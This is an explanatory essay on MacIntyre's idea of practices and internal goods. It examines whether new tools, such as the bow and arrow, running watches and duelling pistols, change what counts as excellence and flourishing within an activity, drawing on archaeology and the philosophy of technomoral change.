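# How new tools change what it means to flourish in a practice, and what follows for the values given to AI systems

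## What are a practice, its internal goods and flourishing?

In moral philosophy, a practice is a complex activity that people carry on together, with its own standards of excellence. Chess, medicine, farming and painting are typical examples. This sense of the word comes from Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981), which defends an Aristotelian approach to ethics against its modern rivals.

People mostly describe new tools as saving time or effort in a practice. A stronger claim is that a new tool can also change which achievements count as excellent, and so what it means to do the activity well. This claim matters for how people live. It also matters to anyone who has to write down the values an AI system should serve, because a list of goods is useful only while those goods stay roughly the same.

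### MacIntyre's definition

Writers in the Western tradition disagree about which human qualities are virtues. Homer's list includes physical strength. The New Testament praises humility, which Aristotle seems to have counted as a vice, and Benjamin Franklin adds cleanliness and silence. In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from chapter 14 of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre uses the concept of a practice to look for what these lists have in common, starting from the activities in which people exercise virtues. His definition of a practice is one very long sentence, which is easier to follow in pieces.

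MacIntyre's definition of a practice begins with a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity", which he explains mostly through examples. He counts chess, the game of football, architecture and farming as practices, but not tic-tac-toe, throwing a football with skill, bricklaying or planting turnips. He also includes physics, history, music and the making of a family or a city. He gives no test for borderline cases and says that the exact range is not important at this stage. Some later readers have wondered whether he underrated bricklaying.

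People who take part in such an activity try to meet its standards of excellence, which are "partially definitive" of the activity, meaning that they help make it what it is. Two people who push chess pieces around a board with no interest in checkmate are not playing chess. A newcomer therefore has to accept the standards before being in a position to question them. In MacIntyre's baseball example, someone who will not accept that others know better when to throw a fast ball will never learn to appreciate good pitching, let alone to pitch. The standards are still open to criticism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* explains that players who gain skill and knowledge can begin to influence them.

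In trying to meet the standards, people achieve what MacIntyre calls goods internal to the activity, which are explained below. As a result, they extend over time both their power to achieve excellence and their "conceptions of the ends and goods involved". A generation of painters who work hard at portraits will paint better ones, and may also arrive at a different idea of what a portrait is for. This last part of MacIntyre's definition matters most for a study of tools, but it is also the hardest to apply to every case. Some commentators doubt that farming satisfies it, since machines and fertilisers have changed how farmers work far more obviously than what they are trying to do.

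### Internal and external goods

MacIntyre introduces internal goods with a story about a very intelligent seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn chess but badly wants sweets and has little chance of getting any. He offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets to play with him once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for each win. He promises to play so that winning is difficult but possible. The child agrees and plays to win.

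At this point the child has every reason to cheat if it will work, and no reason not to. But MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually find other reasons to play, in the particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity that chess calls for. The child will then want to excel in whatever way the game demands, and cheating will defeat only the child, because it takes away what the child then plays for. The example illustrates how two people could make identical moves for the sake of quite different goods. It doesn't prove anything about children, some of whom would presumably go on playing for the sweets.

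Sweets are an external good of chess, as are the money, status and prestige that adults are more likely to play for. Social circumstance attaches these goods to the game, and there is always some other way to get them. The internal goods of chess are available only to people who play chess or a game very like it. MacIntyre calls them internal for two reasons. The first is that people can describe them only in terms of the game and with examples from it, which is why he has to use phrases like "a certain highly particular kind of" skill. The second is that recognising them takes some experience of playing, and he thinks people without that experience are incompetent to judge them.

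The two kinds of good also differ in who benefits. External goods become some individual's property, and typically the more one person has, the less there is for others. People in a practice also compete to excel, but their achievements are good for its whole community. MacIntyre gives the examples of J. M. W. Turner, who transformed the seascape to the benefit of other painters, and the cricketer W. G. Grace, who advanced the art of batting to the benefit of other batsmen. He insists that external goods really are goods too, and that nobody can despise them altogether without a certain hypocrisy.

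His fuller example is painting, in which he finds two internal goods. One is the excellence of the work, which covers both the painter's performance and the finished portrait. The other is the good of the life someone lives in trying to paint well. This distinction matters when thinking about tools, because a new technique might leave the pictures as good as before but make the life of producing them very different, or the reverse.

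MacIntyre also uses internal goods to explain the virtues. A learner has to listen to criticism, give other practitioners their due and take some risks, so honesty, justice and courage are necessary to any practice. He accepts that a great violinist may be a vicious person, but such a violinist depends on other people's virtues to keep the practice going and misses some of what it offers.

### Practices and institutions

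MacIntyre warns against confusing practices, such as chess, physics and medicine, with institutions, such as chess clubs, laboratories and hospitals. Institutions have to raise money and hand out status and power as rewards. Without these external goods, they could not sustain themselves or the practices they support. No practice lasts for long without an institution. But this dependence is always risky, because an institution's need to acquire external goods can crowd out the practitioners' shared care for doing the work well.

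The distinction is useful for thinking about equipment, although MacIntyre does not apply it there. A hospital may buy a machine because it cuts costs, and the doctors may welcome the same machine because it lets them make better diagnoses. If a tool has spread, we can infer that somebody gained from it, but not whether the gain was in internal goods, external goods or both.

### Flourishing as activity

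"Flourishing" is a common translation of the Greek word *eudaimonia*. Older English versions of Aristotle translate it as "happiness", which can mislead modern readers because they tend to think of happiness as a feeling.

Philosophers usually discuss what is good for a person under the heading of well-being. The standard division, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, is between hedonist, desire and objective list theories. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant, which makes well-being a matter of mental states. The familiar objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user a simulated life as enjoyable as they like. Hedonism implies that plugging in would make your life go better, but most people would not want to do it. The main reason they give, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The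 philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), is that they want to do things in the actual world rather than only seem to do them. That points towards desire theories, on which a person's life goes well when their desires are in fact fulfilled, whether or not they feel satisfied.

In *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, Aristotle denies that flourishing, the highest good, is pleasure, honour or wealth. Wealth is only useful for getting other things. Honour depends too much on the people who give it, and those who seek it seem to want reassurance that they are good, which suggests that being good matters more to them. Even virtue is not enough, because a person could have it and sleep through their whole life.

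Aristotle's positive argument starts from roles and crafts. A lyre-player's function is to play the lyre, and a good lyre-player's function is to play it well. If human beings as such have a function, the human good lies in performing it well. Aristotle looks for something peculiar to humans, which rules out growth, since plants have it, and perception, since animals have it. He settles on activity that follows or involves reason. Doing anything well means doing it with the appropriate excellence, or virtue, so the human good is "activity of soul in accordance with virtue". It must also extend over a complete life, since one good day is not enough.

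Aristotle's emphasis on activity matters for practices, and it doesn't depend on his premise that human beings have a function, which many readers will doubt. He compares life to the Olympic Games, where the crown goes to people who compete and not to the strongest or most beautiful people present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Ethics* summarizes the view as "Living well consists in doing something". Living well also involves pleasure, because people who love an activity enjoy doing it well, but the enjoyment belongs to the activity and is not a separate prize.

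The example of the child playing chess helps to separate these views. Suppose the child cheats, wins, collects the sweets and is delighted. The child has felt pleasure and satisfied the desire for sweets, but has achieved none of the goods internal to chess. Flourishing in a practice means achieving its internal goods through excellent activity, and cheating is not excellent activity.

Aristotle also thinks it "impossible, or not easy, to do noble acts without the proper equipment", and he counts friends, riches and political power among the instruments people use. Elsewhere in the same book he lists flutes among the things that people choose for the sake of something else. But a few paragraphs later he describes the flute-player as someone whose good lies in playing well, and the flute-player cannot achieve that good without a flute.

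MacIntyre distinguishes two ways of being a means to an end. Sometimes we can describe the means and the end separately, and several different means would lead to the same end. For example, we can get to the station by bus or by taxi. In other cases we can't properly describe the end without mentioning the means, and he calls such a means internal to its end. He is thinking of the virtues, because exercising them is a central part of a good life rather than preparation for one. He does not extend the point to tools, and the dispute about tools is largely about whether it applies to them.

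### Goals that change

Aristotle tied the human good to a fixed human nature and had little sense that the standards of an activity might have a history. MacIntyre adds that history to the account, writing that practices never have goals fixed for all time and that "the goals themselves are transmuted by the history of the activity". He also holds that this history is always more than improvement in technical skill.

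Portrait painting is MacIntyre's main example. In medieval paintings of saints the face was an icon, and nobody asked whether it looked like the real St Peter. Some Flemish and German painters of the fifteenth century then began to paint recognisable individuals, with heavy eyelids and lines around the mouth, and resemblance replaced the icon. Rembrandt combined the two in naturalistic portraits that are also icons, "of a new and hitherto inconceivable kind". If that phrase is right, no medieval painter could have aimed, even vaguely, at what Rembrandt achieved. MacIntyre also says that practices decline as well as progress.

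He illustrates this with painters but does not discuss their materials. So he allows that the ends of a practice can change, but he does not claim that tools change them.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that a new tool can change what it means to do well can be read in at least three ways, and one example fits all of them. A member of a running club buys a watch. Until then, she and her friends judged a run by how it felt and the order in which they finished. With the watch, she can hold an even pace and compare today's time with last year's. Soon everyone in the club has a watch and talks about personal bests.

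On the instrumental reading, a tool changes only how easily people reach the same goods. The runners always wanted to run well. The watch helps them do that, and a personal best is just a precise measure of something they already cared about.

The realisation reading allows for more change. A fairly general good lasts, perhaps that of testing yourself against your own limits, but the tool changes what a person has to do to achieve it. Runners in this club used to achieve it by hanging on behind a faster friend up a hill, and now they do it by taking ten seconds off a time.

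On the constitutive reading, a tool can create new goods and end old ones. Before there was some way of keeping time, nobody could have pursued a personal best or explained what one was, so it is a new good. The club may also stop admiring runs judged purely by feel, in which case an old good has ended.

In MacIntyre's terms, on the instrumental reading the watch is an external means, one we can leave out when we describe what runners aim for. On the constitutive reading, it is internal to at least one of their ends. On the realisation reading, it is external to the general good but internal to the form that good now takes.

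Advocates of all three readings can accept that the runners train differently, praise different things and feel pleased about different things. They disagree about how to describe the goods involved, so a change in what people do or admire won't show which reading is right. MacIntyre's wording doesn't settle it either. In his definition, people extend their *conceptions* of ends and goods, which could mean that they come to understand better a good that was there all along. His later remark about goals being transmuted sounds more like a change in the goods themselves.

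Running is an easy example because little else depends on it. Hunting with a bow and arrow is a harder example because the hunters also needed the meat.

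## What did the bow and arrow change for hunters?

People hunted with spears for hundreds of thousands of years before the bow appeared. The oldest known spear, a fragment of yew from Clacton-on-Sea in England, is about 400,000 years old. Hunters with any weapon want to eat, so a natural starting point is the instrumental reading, on which a tool only makes the same goods easier to reach. Whether that reading is enough depends on how hunting with a bow differed from hunting with earlier weapons.

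### How the weapons differ

A hunter can throw a spear by hand or with a spear-thrower, a rod with a handle at one end and a hook at the other. Archaeologists often call it an atlatl. The hook fits the tail of a light spear, called a dart, and the rod acts as a lever that launches the dart faster than a hand could. A bow stores energy as the archer bends it and passes that energy to the arrow when the archer releases the string.

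Milks, Parker and Pope (2019), in *External ballistics of Pleistocene hand-thrown spears*, asked six trained javelin athletes to throw copies of a wooden spear about 300,000 years old, from Schöningen in Germany, at a hay bale. They hit it with 58% of their throws at 5 metres, 25% at 10 and 15 metres, 17% at 20 metres and none at 25 metres. Standing the bale upright at 10 metres raised the hit rate from 17% to 33%, so a standing deer might be an easier target than the overall figures suggest. People who grow up throwing spears may also do much better than athletes. According to one report, the Tiwi of northern Australia could accurately throw very heavy spears up to 50 metres, although they usually tried to get closer.

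Bebber, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Atlatl use equalizes female and male projectile weapon velocity*, had 108 people with no experience of either weapon each launch ten darts with a spear-thrower and then throw ten javelins by hand. The darts flew 65% faster on average. After allowing for age and grip strength, the researchers found that men still threw the javelin faster than women, but there was no significant difference between the sexes with the spear-thrower. The study measured only speed and did not test the bow.

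*Experimental archery* (McEwen, Miller and Bergman, 1988) compared various bows with a copy of a spear-thrower from the American Southwest. *Spearthrower performance* (Hutchings and Brüchert, 1997) tested darts of many different weights, though a later reviewer thought the highest speeds it reported were probably too high.

| Projectile | Who launched it | Speed in metres per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
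| Javelin, 800 g | Beginners | 9.8 on average | Bebber and colleagues |
| Copy of a Schöningen spear | Trained athletes | 16.6 on average, at impact | Milks and colleagues |
| Dart, 200 g | Beginners | 16.2 on average | Bebber and colleagues |
| Dart, 195 g | Experimenters | 23 | McEwen and colleagues |
| Darts, 82 to 545 g | Experimenters | Averages of 33 to 47 | Hutchings and Brüchert |
| Arrows | Experimenters | 30 to 60 | McEwen and colleagues |

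The people and equipment differed so much between these experiments that only the broad pattern is meaningful. Arrows are generally the fastest, but a good dart can probably fly as fast as an arrow from a weak bow.

An arrow's speed does not necessarily make it hit harder than a dart or a spear, because it is much lighter. The athletes' spears struck with about 108 joules of energy on average. Whittaker and Pettigrew (2023) measured a dart that hit a bison carcass with 106 joules and still had some energy left when it reached the far side of the torso. In *The Adoption of the Bow and Arrow*, Tomka (2013) tested how well traditional bows could lethally wound animals of different sizes. They worked for antelope and deer but not for larger animals, unless hunters changed their methods. He concludes that the spear-thrower would have been excellent for large game, and that hunters changed weapons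 partly because they had begun to hunt different animals, which would mean the bow was not simply a better tool for the hunting they already did.

The bow has many other advantages, including accuracy, range, speed of shooting and stealth, according to Buchanan, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) in *Rapid adoption of bow technology across western North America ∼1,400 years ago*. An archer needs less room than someone throwing a dart, and can shoot while kneeling, crouching or lying down, or from a tree. But bows are harder to make and maintain, can't deliver large points, work badly in some weather and require both hands, which makes it hard to hold a shield.

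Some of these advantages matter more in war than in hunting. A skilled English longbowman could shoot ten arrows a minute, but that is probably of little use to someone waiting for a single deer. Long range can also matter less to a hunter. Ishi, a Yahi man who hunted with a bow in California in the early twentieth century, shot from close range while hiding beside trails. His bow was useful mainly because he could shoot it from a cramped hiding place.

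Bettinger (2013), in *Effects of the Bow on Social Organization in Western North America*, estimates that the bow more than doubled, and probably tripled, the success of someone trying to kill an animal or a person. Success can't have tripled for every hunter. Hutchings and Brüchert cite a series of boar hunts in Georgia in which spear-throwers hit 51 times and missed 58, with kills at 15 metres on average. Someone who already hits almost half the time can't triple that rate. Bettinger's estimate is more plausible for difficult shots or less skilled throwers.

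### Learning to shoot

Hunters seem to need longer to become good with a bow than with a spear-thrower, or atlatl. Grund (2017), in *Behavioral Ecology, Technology, and the Organization of Labor*, compared the competition scores of archers in the Society for Creative Anachronism, a historical re-enactment group, with those of World Atlatl Association members. She had up to eight years of results and could follow individual competitors, according to WBGO's *Adoption Of Bow Use In Ancient Hunting May Have Set Off Societal Changes* (2017). Scores with the spear-thrower rose quickly from the start, but archers came close to their best only in their fourth year of competition. Children may also have to be older before they can handle a bow.

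Critics have objected that the two sets of scores are hard to compare, and that Grund's learning curves don't account for differences between competitors. The competitors were also hobbyists, who presumably practised less than people who depended on hunting for food. So the four-year figure may not apply to prehistoric hunters, even if the bow is harder to learn.

Hutchings and Brüchert reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the bow probably replaced the spear-thrower because it was easier to use. Both could be right, because a weapon can take years to learn but work in more situations and with less effort once someone has learnt it. Modern users are an uncertain guide to what prehistoric people could do. In 1940 a researcher named Browne declared that the spear-thrower could not be used with any accuracy. After six months of practice, he said, he still couldn't hit a buffalo one time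 in ten at 30 yards.

### When people began to use bows

Wood and sinew rot, so archaeologists usually infer the use of bows from stone points. Small stone points from southern Africa suggest people there used bows about 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. *Archery's signature*, a study of the muscles that archers use, dates the bow to "arguably as early as" 61,700 years ago, give or take 1,500 years. That date is uncertain because, as Buchanan and colleagues point out, archaeologists can never be certain which weapon a stone point belonged to.

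The oldest surviving bows and arrows are far more recent. *Homo sapiens could have hunted with bow and arrow from the onset of the early Upper Palaeolithic in Eurasia* (2025) lists finds about 12,000 years old from two German sites, Mannheim-Vogelstang and Stellmoor, but argues that people in Eurasia could have used bows tens of thousands of years earlier. It dates the earliest objects that archaeologists interpret as spear-thrower hooks to between 24,500 and 21,000 years ago. If the southern African dates are right, the earliest suspected bows are more than twice as old as the earliest suspected spear-throwers. We therefore can't assume that hunters everywhere moved from the spear to the spear-thrower and then to the bow.

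The evidence is much better in western North America, where people have found whole weapons in melting ice and dry caves. Buchanan and colleagues collected 140 radiocarbon dates for 136 weapons that they could identify with confidence, 86 of them spear-throwers or darts and 50 of them bows or arrows. They estimate that the bow first appeared about 1,400 years ago in both the north and the south of the region. These estimates are imprecise, and the range for the south is about 1,000 to 1,800 years ago. They think people most likely invented the bow once and the idea then spread quickly, but they can't rule out separate inventions.

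From California and the Southwest to northern Mexico, the spear-thrower disappeared almost as soon as the bow arrived, but in Alaska and northern Canada people used both weapons for more than a thousand years. Buchanan and colleagues suggest that northern hunters kept a second weapon as insurance, because failing to find food was more dangerous there, and that the spear-thrower may have remained better for some prey or in the colder months. Keeping both weapons fits a wider pattern in which hunter-gatherers far from the equator own more kinds of tools, but the dates alone can't show why any particular hunter kept using a spear-thrower.

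Other archaeologists disagree about the timing. Maschner and Mason (2013), in *The Bow and Arrow in Northern North America*, identify at least four waves of bow use in the north, beginning 12,000 years ago. Buchanan and colleagues reply that any bows this old were probably a separate, earlier occurrence. The dates matter because the bow can only have caused a change in a society if it arrived before that change.

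### Group size, hunting alone and sharing

Bettinger argues that the bow was so reliable that it made groups smaller in many parts of California and the Great Basin, the dry country east of the Sierra Nevada. Presumably a family no longer needed as many other hunters nearby to be sure that somebody would bring back meat. People in the smaller groups were more closely related, and he thinks this encouraged them to put more work into plant foods that had previously seemed not worth the effort.

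On the Californian coast, the bow may have had the opposite effect and led to larger groups. Kennett, Lambert and colleagues argue in *Sociopolitical Effects of Bow and Arrow Technology in Prehistoric Coastal California* (2013) that people used the bow to enforce rules within a group, which allowed groups to grow, and that the larger groups then had an advantage in war. In their view, both developments were essential to the social inequality that emerged between AD 900 and 1300. The biologists Paul Bingham and Joanne Souza believe that societies became more complex wherever people adopted the bow, because it gave groups a safe way to coerce uncooperative members (summarised in Archaeology's *How Bow & Arrow Technology Changed the World*, 2013).

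These accounts don't strictly contradict one another, since Bettinger expects people to have responded differently depending on how they already lived. But if the bow can explain both smaller and larger groups, other conditions must account for much of the difference. The date of the bow's arrival is also uncertain. Bettinger places it between 2,300 and 1,300 years ago, and Kennett and colleagues have the bow spreading across California from about AD 250. If it arrived about 1,400 years ago, or around AD 550, any earlier change in group size must have had another cause.

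Grund thinks that if fewer people could use a bow well, hunting may have become a job for specialists, and that this probably sharpened divisions between men and women and between old and young. She also sees that specialization could have come first. People may already have been dividing up the work as they turned to smaller game and a wider range of foods, and specialist hunters could then have chosen a more demanding weapon. She told the anthropologist Barbara J. King, whose NPR article WBGO republished, that she hadn't "disentangled cause and effect yet".

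It is even harder to tell from arrowheads whether people hunted alone. Written accounts help a little. In Virginia in the early 1600s, the English colonist John Smith saw hunters stalk deer alone, each wearing a deerskin with a stuffed head. He also saw groups use fire and noise to drive deer towards archers in ambush. So the bow suited lone hunters but did not make people hunt alone. Smith wrote roughly a thousand years after the bow had become common, and nobody recorded whether earlier hunters in Virginia had stalked deer alone with darts.

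Arrows can also affect who gets the meat. Lorna Marshall, Richard Lee and other anthropologists who lived among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari in the twentieth century recorded the rule that a large animal belongs to the owner of the first arrow to strike it effectively. The owner must then share out the meat. Hunters often carry arrows that other people have given or lent them, so the owner may be a woman, or an old man who no longer hunts. A man who shoots well therefore does not automatically control the meat.

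A system like this is easier to run with arrows, which are small and easy to lend, than with heavy spears. But people with arrows don't have to adopt the rule, and we don't know how old it is. The rule does show that skill with a bow and a claim to the meat can be quite separate.

### The caribou hunt

To learn what it is like to hunt well with a bow, we need to look at people whose hunting others have observed. Inuit communities in the central Canadian Arctic used the bow until firearms replaced it in the colonial period. Oral histories, films and ethnographers' reports describe how they hunted caribou with it.

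In late summer and early autumn, caribou gathered in huge numbers and moved south across the tundra. They were fat and had new winter coats. Families needed enough dried meat to last until they could hunt sea mammals from the ice, and skins for clothes and tents. Approaching the herd was difficult because the land is flat and caribou can easily outrun people. Anyone who let the animals see, hear or smell them at the wrong moment could ruin the hunt for everybody.

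Families hunted caribou together. They built lines of piled stones to guide the herd, and some people drove the animals towards archers hiding behind stone walls. The explorer Knud Rasmussen described hunters who ran for hours to stay downwind and others who crawled for kilometres through swamps and streams. When archers had to leave cover, they imitated the movements of the caribou. Even their half-kneeling shooting posture resembled the outline of a buck. Each archer also had to judge how his shot would affect the others, because the community needed many animals.

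Learning to do this took years. One film shows a small child shooting a toy bow at animals his mother has made out of snow. Older children practised on targets and then on small prey near the camp. They also helped maintain the stone lines and drive the herd, which taught them how caribou move and what caribou notice. Adults kept practising, partly through archery competitions when groups came together. Most of the archers were men, but the hunt depended on everyone, including those who prepared the skins and stored the meat.

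This hunt called for particular kinds of patience and courage. A patient archer lay in cold water until the herd came within range, and waited a little longer if another archer was not ready. His arrows' range determined how close he had to get, and so what he had to be patient about. The same communities also ambushed caribou from kayaks at river crossings. Those hunters were after meat from the same herd, but they had to be good at quite different things.

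### More meat, new skills or new goods?

Some of what the bow changed fits the instrumental reading well. Hunters with bows could kill more antelope and deer for the same effort, and meat is an external good of hunting, because people can also get food by fishing or gathering plants. People in the south gave up the spear-thrower quickly, which makes sense if they mainly wanted food and could see that the bow supplied more of it. But the instrumental reading doesn't explain everything, even about food. Tomka's results suggest that the bow was worse for the largest animals, so hunters who relied on it had to change what they hunted or how they hunted it.

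The realisation reading fits the caribou hunt better. Hunters with spears surely needed patience and courage too, but for different tasks. Someone throwing a heavy spear at a large animal from 5 metres has to stay calm while it is close enough to charge. An archer among the caribou is probably in less danger from the animals, but may have to stay still and uncomfortable for much longer. We could say that both show courage, in the form their weapon requires. Someone who prefers the instrumental reading could answer that only the circumstances of courage have changed.

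Archery itself is the best candidate for a new good. Before there were bows, nobody could shoot well or admire a well-made arrow. Inuit hunters held archery competitions, and in Japan people practise *kyūdō*, "the way of the bow", as a martial art. In both cases people care about shooting well even when no meat depends on it. They seem to be enjoying good aim, which dart-throwers enjoyed too, but that leaves out most of what an archer has to learn, such as how to hold still as the string is released.

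Making the equipment can also earn respect. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes research among the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people in Tanzania. Earlier studies had found that the Hadza recognised certain people as experts in arrow-making. When researchers asked bow-makers about the mechanics of bows, they found no evidence that some makers knew significantly more than others, and a reputation for making good bows did not seem to depend on this knowledge. So people in a craft can agree about who meets its standards without being able to explain why a good bow works.

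On the constitutive reading, a tool can also end old goods. In the south of western North America, skill with the spear-thrower must have lost most of its value fairly quickly, while in the north a young hunter could still learn both weapons. But a skill that dies out can come back. Members of the World Atlatl Association throw darts for pleasure today, and Grund herself won a novice women's division at a contest in 2011. She threw darts well, but she wasn't hunting, and no one depended on her throws for food. Some modern hunters likewise choose a bow although they could use a rifle.

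We don't know what the first archers valued, because they left no writing and all the people described here as caring about archery lived long after the bow was invented. The first archers may have thought of the bow only as a way to get meat, and pride in fine shooting may have come generations later. Or people may have enjoyed shooting before they hunted with the bow. Bebber and colleagues speculate that the idea for the spear-thrower may have come from digging sticks or children's toys, and for all we know the first bow was a toy too.

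## How does a new tool change what a practice values?

The first hunters to use bows left no written record of what they thought, but there is plenty of evidence about more recent tools. Philosophers of technology use it to study technomoral change, or change in moral norms, values or concepts that technology helps bring about. Most focus on what a whole society considers right or worthwhile, such as its views on privacy or sex. The standards of excellence in a practice are usually narrower, but a tool has to affect what people do or notice before it can change either, so this research is a reasonable place to start.

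### Decisions, relationships and perception

The philosophers John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra have listed ways technology can change morality. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025) summarizes these as effects on people's decisions, their relationships and what they perceive.

People decide differently when a tool gives them a new option or makes an old one cheaper or safer. The usual example is the contraceptive pill. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, points out that the risk of pregnancy had helped enforce the norm of female chastity, and that women who took the pill could ignore the norm "unpunished". New options can also create duties. Someone who can't swim has no duty to save a drowning person, but may acquire that duty by learning to swim or finding a boat.

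Swierstra applies this to sport. Hardly anyone objects to the biological differences between athletes, because nobody can do much about them. If gene doping could remove these differences, leaving them alone would become a choice, and people might start to ask whether fair competition requires doping. So a tool could change what fairness requires in a sport even if everyone cared about fairness as much as before.

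Tools also change who people depend on and what they expect from one another. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates worries that the alphabet will make memory skills unnecessary and that written texts will give ordinary people access to knowledge meant only for their natural rulers. Similarly, in any practice where learners spend years with a master, a book or machine that teaches part of what the master knows can reduce the master's power to decide who learns and what counts as good work.

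A tool changes perception when it reveals or hides something. When Swierstra was young, it was polite to offer guests a cigarette. X-rays and computer analysis have since shown people what smoking does, and the same offer would now shock guests. Central heating mostly hides people's effect on the local environment, which they can easily see when they chop their own firewood. In a practice, an instrument can let judges see a quality they could previously only guess at, as the watch did for the running club.

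None of these effects is automatic, because people also need concepts to make sense of what a tool has changed. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* makes this its main point, with brain death as one example. Swierstra describes how surgeons who wanted to transplant vital organs needed a donor whose bodily functions had not completely stopped, but taking such organs from a living person was clearly immoral. Defining death as brain death solved that problem. Cyclosporin, a drug that suppresses immune reactions, then made transplants a mainstream treatment. Patients began to claim them as a right, and organs soon ran short. People in the Netherlands have argued since the 1970s about whether to address the shortage with better technology, such as artificial organs, or with different consent rules.

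Medicine is a practice in MacIntyre's sense, and this example shows that a change in a practice can have several kinds of causes. Surgeons could not have become excellent at transplanting organs without the drug, but they also needed other people to agree on when a patient had died.

### When familiar standards stop working

To explain the order in which these changes happen, Swierstra draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, who thought that morality mostly consists of routines. People follow these routines without thinking, and the routines work best that way. For example, nobody should have to deliberate about whether to kill an annoying colleague. Swierstra calls this routine morality "cold". When a new technology disrupts a routine, people have to reflect and argue, which he calls "hot" ethics. They may eventually settle on a new routine or go back to the old one.

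Van de Poel and Kudina's *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022) also starts from Dewey but describes the middle of this process in more detail. It treats values as tools for judging situations, which people carry over from earlier experience and at least partly share. Sometimes people face what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which they feel that something is wrong but can't yet say what. Their immediate reactions clash with their general values. They then try out ways of understanding the situation and acting on it, and may revise those values as they go.

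In their simplest example, Jane is very hungry and has only four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants all four but also believes in sharing, and decides that she can fairly take three because he is less hungry. They call the change value dynamism if her new idea of fairness applies only to this lunch, and value adaptation if she and many other people come to think that fairness in general means sharing according to need. They use value emergence for cases in which people's existing values don't help and a new one develops.

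Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and an internet connection, shows how a device can start this process. When Google introduced it in 2013, it treated privacy as control over information, which it promised to the wearer. This did not help other people, who could not tell whether a wearer was filming them on a date or in a gym locker room. People started to describe privacy in other ways, including as civil inattention, the habit of politely ignoring strangers in public. Van de Poel and Kudina count this mainly as value dynamism, and as adaptation to the extent that the new ideas spread to other digital technologies.

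Their example of value emergence is sustainability. Plato worried about the damage that farming and mining could do, and the word dates from 1713, when it referred to replenishing German forests. But people didn't start applying sustainability as a value to almost everything until the late twentieth century, after industrial disasters and a well-known 1987 United Nations report.

These kinds of change are often hard to tell apart. Van de Poel and Kudina classify the European "right to be forgotten", which dates from 2014 and lets people demand the removal of some online information about them, as value adaptation. They admit that someone could call it a new value, or just a new application of an old one, since a British law of 1974 already let people leave some criminal convictions behind. The realisation and constitutive readings disagree in much the same way about whether a personal best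 is a new good. *Understanding value change* separates descriptive accounts, which explain how people's values come to differ, from the normative question of whether moral values themselves can change. Even a detailed description of how people's values change can't settle that question.

This account also explains changes in values better when a new tool causes trouble than when people enjoy it. Van de Poel and Kudina suggest that people may have no need to inquire when their immediate reactions fit the values they already hold. But practitioners often welcome a new tool. When the first watch arrived, nobody in the running club felt that anything was wrong. The runners enjoyed comparing times, and their standards changed anyway. Unease may come later, perhaps when an older member notices that nobody talks about the hill any more.

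Swierstra compares morality to a force field in which values pull with different strengths. He says people mostly agree about which values are important but disagree about which should take priority when they conflict. A technology can make one value pull harder without adding or removing any. On this view, the runners may have always cared about both toughness and an even pace, and the watch may have made pace count for more. Such changes are probably common in practices, and they are easy to mistake for the arrival of a new good.

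### From swords to pistols

Hopster, Arora and colleagues (2022), in *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs*, look at larger changes. They call a radical change in the morally significant practices of a group or society a "technomoral revolution" when technology plays a noteworthy part in it. One of their examples is duelling in Britain, where a single change of equipment affected nearly everything about how people duelled.

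Aristocratic men in early modern Europe fought duels to defend their honour, for example after an insult or an accusation of theft. They mostly used swords until the eighteenth century, when pistols gradually took over. One reason was that people thought pistols were fairer. There is also some evidence that fewer aristocrats were learning to fence.

The pistol made skill much less important in a duel. A swordsman needed years of training, and a small advantage in skill could decide the fight. Early pistols were so inaccurate that even a good shot would often miss. A duellist now had to stand still while another man fired at him, and perhaps do it again, because each pistol had to be reloaded or replaced between shots. A sword fight could be more or less continuous, which left less time to be afraid.

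Pistols also gave duellists a new way to show courage. After surviving his opponent's shot, a duellist could fire into the air or decline to fire, which proved that he was willing to risk his life and had no wish to kill. A swordsman could spare a man he had disarmed, but in doing so he also showed that he was the better fighter. Firing into the air showed nerve and restraint without showing any skill, so a poor marksman could do it as well as a good one.

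The change from swords to pistols let more people fight duels. Aristocrats generally owned swords and had learned to use them in their youth, but most other people had not. Pistols were easier to get and took less practice, so businessmen and tradesmen could take part too. Fencing masters presumably had less to offer someone who expected to duel with a pistol.

Duellists restricted how they used the new weapon. As pistols became more accurate, they discouraged sights and rifling, the grooves inside a barrel that make a bullet fly straighter. They also stood further apart and agreed in advance how many shots to exchange. Gentlemen in the early 1700s often carried swords and could fight almost immediately, but few carried pistols. Having to fetch pistols gave tempers time to cool and friends a chance to intervene. As a result, a duel with pistols was less likely to kill anyone than a duel with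 swords.

By the middle of the nineteenth century, duelling in Britain had died out. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that this happened partly because middle-class men had taken it up, so a duel no longer marked a man as a gentleman. Cartoons and the popular press also made duellists look ridiculous. Hopster and colleagues add that pistols helped middle-class men take up duelling. If they are right, a tool that made duelling easier and safer also helped to remove the reason for doing it.

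The historical evidence that pistols ended the duel is fairly weak, and much weaker than the evidence that they changed what duellists did and how they showed courage. Shoemaker, whose research on London supplies many of the details above, rejects the idea that duelling declined because it spread down the social scale. He compared duels from 1660 to 1724 with duels from 1775 to 1800 and found that the vast majority of duellists in both periods were gentlemen, although the proportion of others rose. He thinks duelling declined because men came to admire gentleness and self-control more, and could defend their reputations through the courts or statements in newspapers. Pistols had also been the normal weapon for decades before duelling disappeared, which leaves plenty of time for other causes.

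Duelling is also an awkward example of a practice. Although it had elaborate standards and required even enemies to cooperate, men mainly gained reputation from it, which MacIntyre counts as an external good. They could also gain it through the courts and newspapers Shoemaker describes. Fencing is a better candidate for internal goods. Those goods survived the switch to pistols, since people still fence, but they no longer have anything to do with defending one's honour.

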